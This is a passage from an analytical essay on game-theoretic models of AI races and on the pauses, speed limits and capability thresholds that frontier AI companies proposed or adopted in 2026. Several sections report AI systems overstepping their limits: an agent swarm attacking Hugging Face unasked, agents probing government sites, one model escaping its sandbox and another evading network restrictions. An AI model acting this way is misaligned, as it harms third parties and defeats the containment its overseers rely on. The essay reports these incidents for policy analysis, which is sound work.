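This model is hard to apply to companies mainly because of the cost of disaster, *C*. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so for a company that cares only about profit, *C* is roughly zero. A follower 0.1 behind would then pause only if second place were worth at least 74 percent as much as first. That may be realistic in a market with room for several sellers, but not if the winner can shut the others out. A company whose leaders fear for their own lives would have a much higher *C*.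 The model uses the same *C* for both players, so it can't show what happens when they disagree about the danger.

Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible as concern about superintelligence grows, and they cite open letters, polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but it doesn't show that any government thinks a disaster would be several times as bad as winning would be good.

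Experimental evidence that followers gamble is weak. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a participant forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps, but unsafe choices raised the participant's own risk of a setback. The data supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the level of risk and participants' attitudes to it.

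In a later exploratory analysis, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often when both players had just played safe. This result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A more consistent finding was that participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. Unlike an AI disaster, a setback in the experiment hurt only the participant who took the risk.

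*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that a follower may be more cautious. If it is not very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### Knowing how close a rival is

Emery-Xu and colleagues study how a race changes when states know more about each other. As in the 2016 model, each state divides its effort between safety and performance, but luck also affects who wins. Each state may know both states' capabilities, only its own, or neither.

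Learning a rival's capability can reduce or increase the danger. Two states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut back sharply on safety if they discover they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small advantage matters. In one set of simulations, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until a performance advantage of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. Beyond that point, luck matters less and public knowledge is more dangerous.

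Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a state that wrongly believes it is behind may take needless risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its missiles quickly. When the United States learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

The best public AI models are similar in capability, so in this model of the race, publishing more test results could increase the danger if a small advantage were likely to decide the winner.

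### How long a leader can pause alone

A follower that copies the leader slows down as it catches up, because less remains to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader.

Suppose the follower is 12 points behind and gains 2 points a month, 0.4 from its own research and 1.6 from copying. At that speed, it would reach the leader's present level in six months. But if the leader stops, copying yields less each month. After six months the gap is still 3.7 points and the follower is gaining only 0.9 points a month, so it needs about 12 months to catch up. In general, the catch-up time is

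ln(1 + *u*)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the follower's initial progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. Here δ is 1.6/12, or about 0.13, and *u* is 4.

Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and calculates that they are consistent if copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. In a simpler version of the model, this share falls from 94 percent with a four-month lead to 58 percent with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the share directly.

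In this scenario, a leader can pause alone for 12 months without being overtaken. If it spends the time on safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent. Those figures assume that the danger ends for both countries once one of them completes development, perhaps because the winner can then protect everyone. If the follower's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, the pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 94 percent.

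A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for longer. In the 12-point example, the follower never overtakes the leader as long as the leader gains at least 0.4 points a month, the amount the follower gains from its own research. If the leader gained 1 point a month, its lead would shrink and level off at 4.5 points.

Leading AI companies would probably have less time than this. They do much of their own research, and a follower that relied only on its own work would close a six-month lead in six months. Recent leads among the top companies have also been much shorter than that.

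### Why the time to answer cheating runs out

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays fixed, but their computing power may keep growing. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips and so catches up faster. In the example, doubling the follower's own research from 0.4 to 0.8 points a month cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8, and doubling it again cuts it to about 5. In Gan's full model, computing power doubles every six months, and the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months for a follower that starts cheating one year into the pause and 5.7 months for one that starts after two years.

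A freeze can therefore preserve the leader's capability lead but halve its lead in time. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own development in the time that remains.

Gan uses a game to show when this would end an agreement. The countries first agree on how much monitoring to pay for, and then each decides whether to pause or cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time. If its rival finds out and restarts, both get 1.0, the same as in an open race. A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent.

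As the catch-up time shrinks, the countries must pay for more monitoring to keep the same chance of detection.

| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Shortly before month 19, the value falls below the 1.0 that each country would get from racing, so neither would keep paying for the monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32, but at twice the cost it could never start. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement could last only until about month 11.

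Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. A 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two-thirds of the time.

The results also depend on the assumption that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. In the scenario, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the final milestone first. The agreement therefore needs such strict monitoring only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

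The leader's threat to restart must also be believable. When Gan uses the scenario's own estimates of the danger, a race is at first so risky that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, but the agreement works only between about months 6 and 10.

Rivals with similar resources have less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and the two could not sustain an agreement at the original monitoring cost. Two closely matched AI companies might have the same problem, but a government could require them to accept inspections they didn't think were worth the cost. It could also limit new chips during a freeze, which would slow the fall in catch-up time.

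### Paying a follower with discoveries

A leader might instead share technology with a follower in return for its staying out of the race, as Stafford and Trager (2022) propose in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have given up nuclear weapons use civilian nuclear technology.

In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery, an accident that harms both states, or both. Any new discovery at the frontier might be "transformative AI", which ends the race. From then on, the winner gains and the loser suffers in every period.

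Under the proposed deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both resume competing as they would have without it. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the follower gets useful technology without paying for research. Accidents become less common because only one state does research and the follower receives technology the leader has already tested.

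The deal restrains only the follower. The leader continues its research and, unlike under a freeze, eventually reaches the most powerful technology. The deal could still make the leader more careful, since no rival is close to overtaking it, but its terms don't require that.

Cash often works less well than shared discoveries because the gap keeps growing while the leader pays. Suppose a follower ten discoveries behind would no longer find it worthwhile to race. The leader would stop paying at that point. A follower that saw this coming would start racing again when it was nine behind, so the leader would have little reason to pay it when it was eight behind. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the deal can fail from the start. A single large payment doesn't help, because the follower can take the money and keep racing. Sharing discoveries keeps the follower close enough to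 threaten a return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to continue sharing.

Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology works and cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far away. In other cases, both methods work or only cash does.

The effect of the gap between leader and follower depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. If they are worth little, a follower far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without being paid to. If they are worth more, even a distant follower keeps researching, and a leader that feels safe may not share its technology. A deal may then require a gap that is neither too small nor too large.

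In one of the paper's examples, a state doing research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative. A deal works when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries. If losing the race were only a quarter as bad, a deal wouldn't work at any gap, because the leader would no longer fear a race enough to share.

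Sharing can also work despite some secrecy. Even if the leader can't see the follower's research, the follower may comply because secret research is expensive and an accident would reveal it. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at regular intervals. That deal may collapse even if the leader is honest, though, because the leader may run out of discoveries to share, which will look like cheating.

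Unlike states, companies can sign contracts that a court will enforce, so a leader could pay a follower in cash or shares with less risk that either would back out. But such a payment would raise the same antitrust problem as a cartel's side payments. In the model, a follower can resume research at any time, but a company that stopped frontier research would probably lose staff and investors, which would weaken its threat to return even if the leader kept sharing technology.

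In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, however, Gan considers three companies that publish all their capability findings immediately, so none can get ahead. Each bears the full danger that its research adds. The share of computing power they devote to capability research falls from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent.

Gan notes that in practice companies would publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. A leader would also lose its advantage, as it would under a ceiling, so it has much less reason to accept publishing its research than to accept the limited sharing that Stafford and Trager propose.

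### Where the models agree and why they differ

All four models suggest that restraint is fragile when rivals are nearly level, as the top AI companies are in late 2026. Close rivals may cut corners on safety, have too little time to respond to cheating, or keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop.

The models give different results for large leads. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a distant follower is the hardest to persuade, while in Stafford and Trager's it may drop out without being asked. This is largely because Stafford and Trager's follower must pay for research, whereas the only downside of racing for Roussel and colleagues' follower is the risk of disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, at a gap of 0.5 and with σ at 0.1, racing against a paused leader would improve the follower's payoff by less than 2 percent of the value of winning, even if a disaster did it no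 harm beyond the loss of the prize. A small research cost would therefore be enough to keep it out. Frontier AI is very expensive, so a distant company is probably more likely to give up than their model implies, unless investors or a government will fund it despite the poor odds.

Information about rivals also has opposite effects depending on whether there is an agreement. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state makes one choice, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk it takes in the race. In the agreements that Gan and Stafford and Trager describe, the parties can respond to what they learn, so information helps deter cheating. Test results might therefore speed up a race between companies that have no agreement and help sustain restraint between companies that have one.

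The effect of sharing technology depends on whether the leader is still advancing. When Gan halves the rate at which the follower copies a paused leader, the follower takes about 15 months to catch up instead of 12, so sharing capability research during a pause would leave the leader less time to respond. In Stafford and Trager's deal, the leader replaces each discovery it shares with a newer one, so its lead stays the same.

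A bigger prize makes restraint harder when all the leader can offer the follower is to pause too. If the leader can also offer to share technology, a bigger prize may help, because a leader with more to lose from a race will give up more to prevent one.

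## What the leading companies proposed and did

Cartel theory and the arithmetic of leads both suggest that a leader will favour restraint that keeps it ahead. Senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three top-ranked companies in November 2026, have all called for slower development. A company gives up almost nothing by making such a call, but it loses time when it delays a model in a race where leads last weeks or months, so a delay is better evidence of what it will accept.

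### The calls of June and July

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's head of internal research, Marina Favaro, and its head of policy, Jack Clark, warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They proposed a global agreement to pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Anthropic wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development (quoted in the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). It would support a pause only if several well-funded companies near the frontier, in several countries, would "agree to stop under the same conditions", according to Fortune (2026). The companies would also need a credible way to prove that they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*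 reports that Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

A stop on identical terms would be a freeze, which keeps the leader ahead, and requiring proof of compliance addresses cheating. But Anthropic did not offer to slow down alone, so the June proposal is little evidence of what it would give up.

A July staff petition, "Pacing the Frontier", called for the ability to slow down but did not specify a speed. Mowshowitz collected reactions to the word "pacing" in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, interpreted "pause" as stepping on the brakes and "pacing" as not bolting a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour. Another commentator did not know how anyone would measure the speed limit.

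### Nine hours on 12 September

By September the idea had reached the chief executives. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rivals, at an OpenAI staff meeting. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay the next morning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

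He did not propose to halt training. Pacing, as he defined it, means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.
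3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Evaluators don't slow companies down, but without them companies couldn't tell whether their rivals were keeping to a speed limit, so the second step probably depends on the first.

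*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the responses to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops frontier models, wrote that "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, responded at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed working through. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

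Anthropic then ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index and Google seventh, so companies in very different positions endorsed the same essay on the same day. This was easy because Amodei had not said how fast any company could advance, or whether a follower could advance faster than a leader. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the calls for restraint were a bid to shape regulation in their favour.

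### How much of a lead pacing would use up

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was referring to two separate leads, one over rival companies and one over other countries.

The commercial half of Amodei's promise can't hold for every company. In the earlier hypothetical example, a common speed limit didn't weaken the leader's position against its rival, but it kept the follower from gaining on the leader. A company that expects to overtake the leader would therefore have reason to doubt the promise.

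In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed AI development by more than their lead over authoritarian states, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Parekh reports that Amodei later said this lead was rarely more than six to 12 months.

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent it on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems behave as people intend. But he estimates that democracies could gain a year at most by slowing down without China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with American companies if they stopped, which implies the same limit. A second year would require Chinese restraint or a longer American lead, which helps explain why Amodei wants both talks with China and continued export controls.

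The kind of slowdown that best protects the leading company's position also most reduces the country's lead over China. If Anthropic alone delays a model by six weeks, it may lose its place, but the United States loses almost nothing, because OpenAI and Google are at about the same level and carry on. If all the American companies delay by six weeks, they keep their places but use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, the average that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

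### The five principles of November

On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel with an outline for legislation. He called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", less than six months after his company had asked for an option to pause. A leading company that cared only about its rank should have favored a freeze. His reasons for rejecting one included the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

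His first three principles concern oversight. As Parekh summarises them, companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they began to train it, when they began to use it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies, or testers they license, could block both releases and internal training. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

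Amodei's last two principles are "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI". Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. He wrote that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

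If a company trains a new frontier model every 180 days, and its research goes half as fast while it can't use the newest one, a 14-day wait sets its research back roughly a week per model, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back roughly 30 to 45 days. The real setback is probably smaller. METR found that AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so losing all AI help would roughly halve the speed, but a waiting company can still use its previous model.

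Which companies have to wait could matter more than how long they wait. In the invented example, the follower catches up with the leader in month 24 without any restraint. If a 90-day wait slows both companies by 25%, the follower catches up in month 32, but if it slows only the leader, that happens in month 12.

Anthropic applies its own wait to each model that "advances the frontier", a phrase quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If a law used the same test, a follower could use a new model without waiting if it only matched the leader's. If the law instead compared each model with the same company's previous one, both the leader and the follower would have to wait.

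The fifth principle is closer to a ceiling. In September, Amodei considered two ways to pace the frontier. Governments could limit the computing power that companies use for capability research, or block models that reach a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers thresholds, with a qualified agency in charge, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train, since the agency could stop a training run even without imminent danger.

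Such a threshold would be the same for every company the law covers, but the leader would reach it first. Companies that don't count as near the frontier would be exempt until they caught up.

The effect on the lead depends on whether followers have to repeat the leader's safety work. Suppose the threshold in the invented example is 106, which the leader reaches in month 3, and the leader then needs two months to satisfy the agency. If the follower also needs two months at the threshold, it catches up in month 26 instead of 24. If the follower can copy the leader's safety methods and pass without stopping, it catches up in month 16.

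Amodei wants companies to copy each other's safety methods. In his "Race to the Top" strategy, Anthropic publishes its methods and rivals adopt them under pressure from job candidates and customers. The better this works, the more of the delay falls on the leader. He wrote that the strategy works best for the company in front, even though being ahead speeds up the whole field, so staying ahead is part of his safety argument as well as his business.

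The principles may not become law soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats to push for a bill when they take control of Congress in January, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports this, as well as Amodei's view that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

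### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's largest known sacrifice is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

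He wrote, in a passage that Lotz quotes, that a "six-week delay is very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI's figures support this. Before Fable 5.2, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on Epoch AI's index was only about seven weeks of progress, so a six-week delay could decide which company is in first place.

Parekh reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capability leads. Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better tools for detecting misuse.

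Stopping releases was probably a smaller sacrifice than delaying pretraining. Anthropic could stop releasing models while its newest product, Fable 5.2, was still ahead. A company that stops releases can also keep using unreleased models for its own research, except during the 14-day wait.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier in November, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, The Straits Times reported. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the delay costing Anthropic little, or with a reputation for caution being worth more than the time lost.

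Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic can drop them. Still, Anthropic took them without waiting for its rivals, whereas in June it had supported a pause only if its rivals paused too. In the earlier comparison of restraints, pausing alone was the worst outcome for the leader.

### OpenAI's pauses and its proposed limits

OpenAI stopped work for longer than a day or two at least twice in 2026, both times after its systems escaped their limits. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was pausing frontier training and shifting resources to safety because an unreleased model had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test it. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (Axios, August 2026) described a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

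Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI's first pause came in July, when the attack on Hugging Face became public. OpenAI announced a second on 25 September, a few days after another model got around its network restrictions. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as new problems appeared.

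That pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the newest models with outside tools, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. ChatGPT and the service for developers continued. OpenAI also abandoned the training run that had gone wrong and planned to start a new one with more alignment work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, so it lasted 11 days.

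The pause lasted only eleven days, though the abandoned run may have cost more than the pause itself. OpenAI could also keep earning money from its products in the meantime. Siddiqui reported that the company was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. If it could use idle training chips to serve paying customers, a pause during such a shortage would cost it less than usual.

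On 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. By mid-November outsiders were testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

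These pauses resemble the first half of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a developer stops when its model fails a safety test. The second half, in which other developers with similar models also stop, did not happen, although Amodei had argued that every company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own. Anthropic had taken some comparable steps after incidents with its own models. According to 北京商报, the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze part of its reinforcement learning and paused non-essential training.

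OpenAI made its main proposal for other companies on 30 November, hours after Amodei's sequel. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described competition as a source of progress and choice, but argued that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (Downes, 2026). Downes also quotes a second principle, which would require companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. OpenAI suggests tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

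Downes, who writes about learning technology, thinks this amounts to no limits, since the limits can always move. That is an overstatement if companies must prove their safeguards first. But Parekh points out that OpenAI names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement, whereas Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run. If each company judges its own safeguards, the company most eager to advance will decide how much the thresholds restrain anyone.

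### Google DeepMind and the White House accord

Google DeepMind's public support for pacing consists mainly of Hassabis's message of 12 September. It has not publicly matched Anthropic's waiting period or either company's training delays. Google's new models were also moving it quickly up the rankings that autumn, so it had a lot to lose from a rule that fixed every company's place. But Google's developers had probably begun work on those models well before Hassabis wrote, so the releases don't show that he was insincere.

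Google did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Musk's xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks into other systems
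- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, gives leading and lagging companies the same duties, and does not limit how fast companies advance or how capable their systems become. Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. Condon reported that Trump had said days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China.

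Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Under a later agreement, the accord's outside auditors might be able to confirm that a company had slowed down, depending on how much access they get. An auditor who checks safety controls may not know what a company is training.

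### How the measures would change a lead

A freeze, a speed limit or a ceiling applies to every company, so it affects a company's lead differently than if that company slowed down alone.

| Measure | Proposal or action | Kind of restraint | Effect on the leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's option to pause (June) | Proposal | Freeze or speed limit | A freeze keeps it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | Petition | Speed limit, with no speed given | Depends on the speed |
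| Embedded evaluators (September) | Action by Anthropic | None | None directly |
| White House accord (September) | Voluntary promise | None | None directly |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days (November) | Proposal | Speed limit | Lengthens it if all wait, shortens it if only the leader does |
| Capability thresholds (November) | Proposals by Amodei and OpenAI | Ceiling that rises with safety | Shortens it if followers can copy safety methods |
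| Waiting period of 14 days (November) | Action by Anthropic | Speed limit for one company | Shortens it slightly |
| Pretraining delay of six weeks (November) | Action by Anthropic | Pause by one company | Shortens it |
| Training pauses (August and September) | Actions by OpenAI | Pause by one company | Lengthens it if OpenAI is behind |
| Delayed releases (September and November) | Actions by OpenAI and Anthropic | None, since internal work can continue | Affects released models most |

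Anthropic moved away from a freeze between June and November, and by the end of November the two companies with the strongest public models both favoured thresholds that the leader would reach first. These positions don't fit the simple pattern in which leaders want freezes and followers want ceilings. The two companies may have found thresholds easy to support because neither has set a capability level for them. A threshold far above today's models would stop nobody for now, and one that a company expects to pass with its existing safeguards would mainly hold back its rivals.

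## How companies behind the leaders responded

A freeze keeps followers behind, so they would be expected to reject one first. The calls for restraint in September 2026 were only a rough test of this, because Dario Amodei's essay didn't specify how fast any company should go. Followers had reason to object if they expected a common speed limit, but to agree if they expected only the leaders to slow down.

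On 4 September, eight days before the essay, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI fourth, and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI fifth and sixth. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown, but Musk endorsed it. The Chinese government was hostile, but the Chinese developers' views are mostly unknown.

### Meta before and after it caught up

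Meta is the best available test of whether a company's rank determines the kind of restraint it wants, because its rank changed within a few months while Zuckerberg kept restating his view.

Meta began the summer behind the leading AI companies. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a staff meeting reported on 2 July. Zuckerberg told employees that work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, "has not accelerated in the way we expected" over the previous four months. A reorganisation that involved large job cuts had not yet produced the hoped-for results either. Meta was not short of money, since in April it had raised its capital spending forecast for the year to between $125 billion and $145 billion. Zuckerberg expected more benefit from that spending within three to six months.

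In August, Zuckerberg called balance of power "the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone* and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He wanted to share superintelligence "with as many people and businesses as possible", according to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*. So he held the view behind his September answer a month before Amodei asked the question.

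In a post on X on 15 September, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to "move at the pace required to train its models safely", and can do so by itself. Later that month he told NBC News, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," as quoted in Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Within days, Meta signed the White House accord on outside audits and shared standards, so he was evidently willing to coordinate on oversight, though not on speed.

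In the week of 12 October, Meta released two new models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. In an interview with the Financial Times, Zuckerberg said that Meta had reached the frontier, and he again rejected a coordinated slowdown, according to Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*. In Meta's own tests, the models beat OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in areas such as coding and memory. Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company, described "a material jump in intelligence over previous Meta models", and another, Vals, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks.

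If Zuckerberg's answer had depended only on Meta's rank, he should have become more open to restraint as Meta moved up. He did not, but this is a weak test. Meta had caught up with the leaders without clearly passing them, and it was still gaining ground. A company that is gaining ground loses from a freeze even if it is close to the front. Meta also planned about twice as much capital spending for 2026 as in 2025, so it could expect to speed up further. And only four weeks separated the September post from the October interview, a short time to reverse a public position.

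Meta's rank may also have changed less than it seems. The company was already third on Artificial Analysis' index when Zuckerberg first refused, well above Google, whose AI chief supported Amodei's essay. The July admission was about agents, while the index measures models more generally.

### Zuckerberg's case for slowing down alone

Zuckerberg's main example was Meta's assistant, Muse, which the company held back for several months to make it safer and more secure. He stressed that Meta did this without first asking its rivals to do the same.

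Outsiders can't easily tell how much that delay hurt Meta. Muse came out in September, so the delay probably overlapped with the months when Meta's work on agents was going more slowly than Zuckerberg had hoped. A company can also keep training its next model while it holds back a product. Muse went to the top of Apple's App Store when it came out, which suggests Meta lost little by waiting.

He also argued that customers reward safety. In his view, people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, so a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. If he is right, companies don't face a prisoner's dilemma, because the careful company is also the one that wins. Sam Altman of OpenAI disagrees. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that safety measures "have significant costs" and that progress should be slower than it could be. Much of the argument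 over coordination depends on whether safety is profitable, because a company doesn't need promises from its rivals to do something that already makes it money.

However, customers can only punish behavior they see. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in August was unreleased, so it had no customers to lose. An agent can also harm somebody else while doing exactly what its user asks.

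Liability could cover some of those cases. Zuckerberg wrote that labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Reuters reports that Meta itself agreed in August to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US states that it had misled consumers about the dangers of its social media platforms to children and teenagers. The settlement equals only about an eighth of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, and it came long after the platforms had spread. Liability works even less well against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

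Only one of Zuckerberg's suggestions would directly limit research. He said that Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people rather than to racing towards AI that improves itself, and that other labs could do the same. He gave no percentage. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve at least 70 percent of computing power for customers is similar, except that it would bind everyone.

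A rule that made every company reserve 70 percent of its AI infrastructure for customers would suit Meta fairly well, because companies with more infrastructure would have more left for everything else. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview with Zuckerberg and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, puts Meta's AI infrastructure at more than five gigawatts. A company with five gigawatts would have 1.5 left under the rule, while one with two gigawatts would have 0.6.

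Leaving each company to set its own pace also helps a follower that doesn't intend to slow down. In the invented example above, the follower catches up in 48 months if both companies halve their speed, but in eight months if only the leader does. So a follower has two reasons to stay out of an agreement, because joining would slow its own progress and it gains if the others slow down without it. Small firms stay out of cartels for similar reasons.

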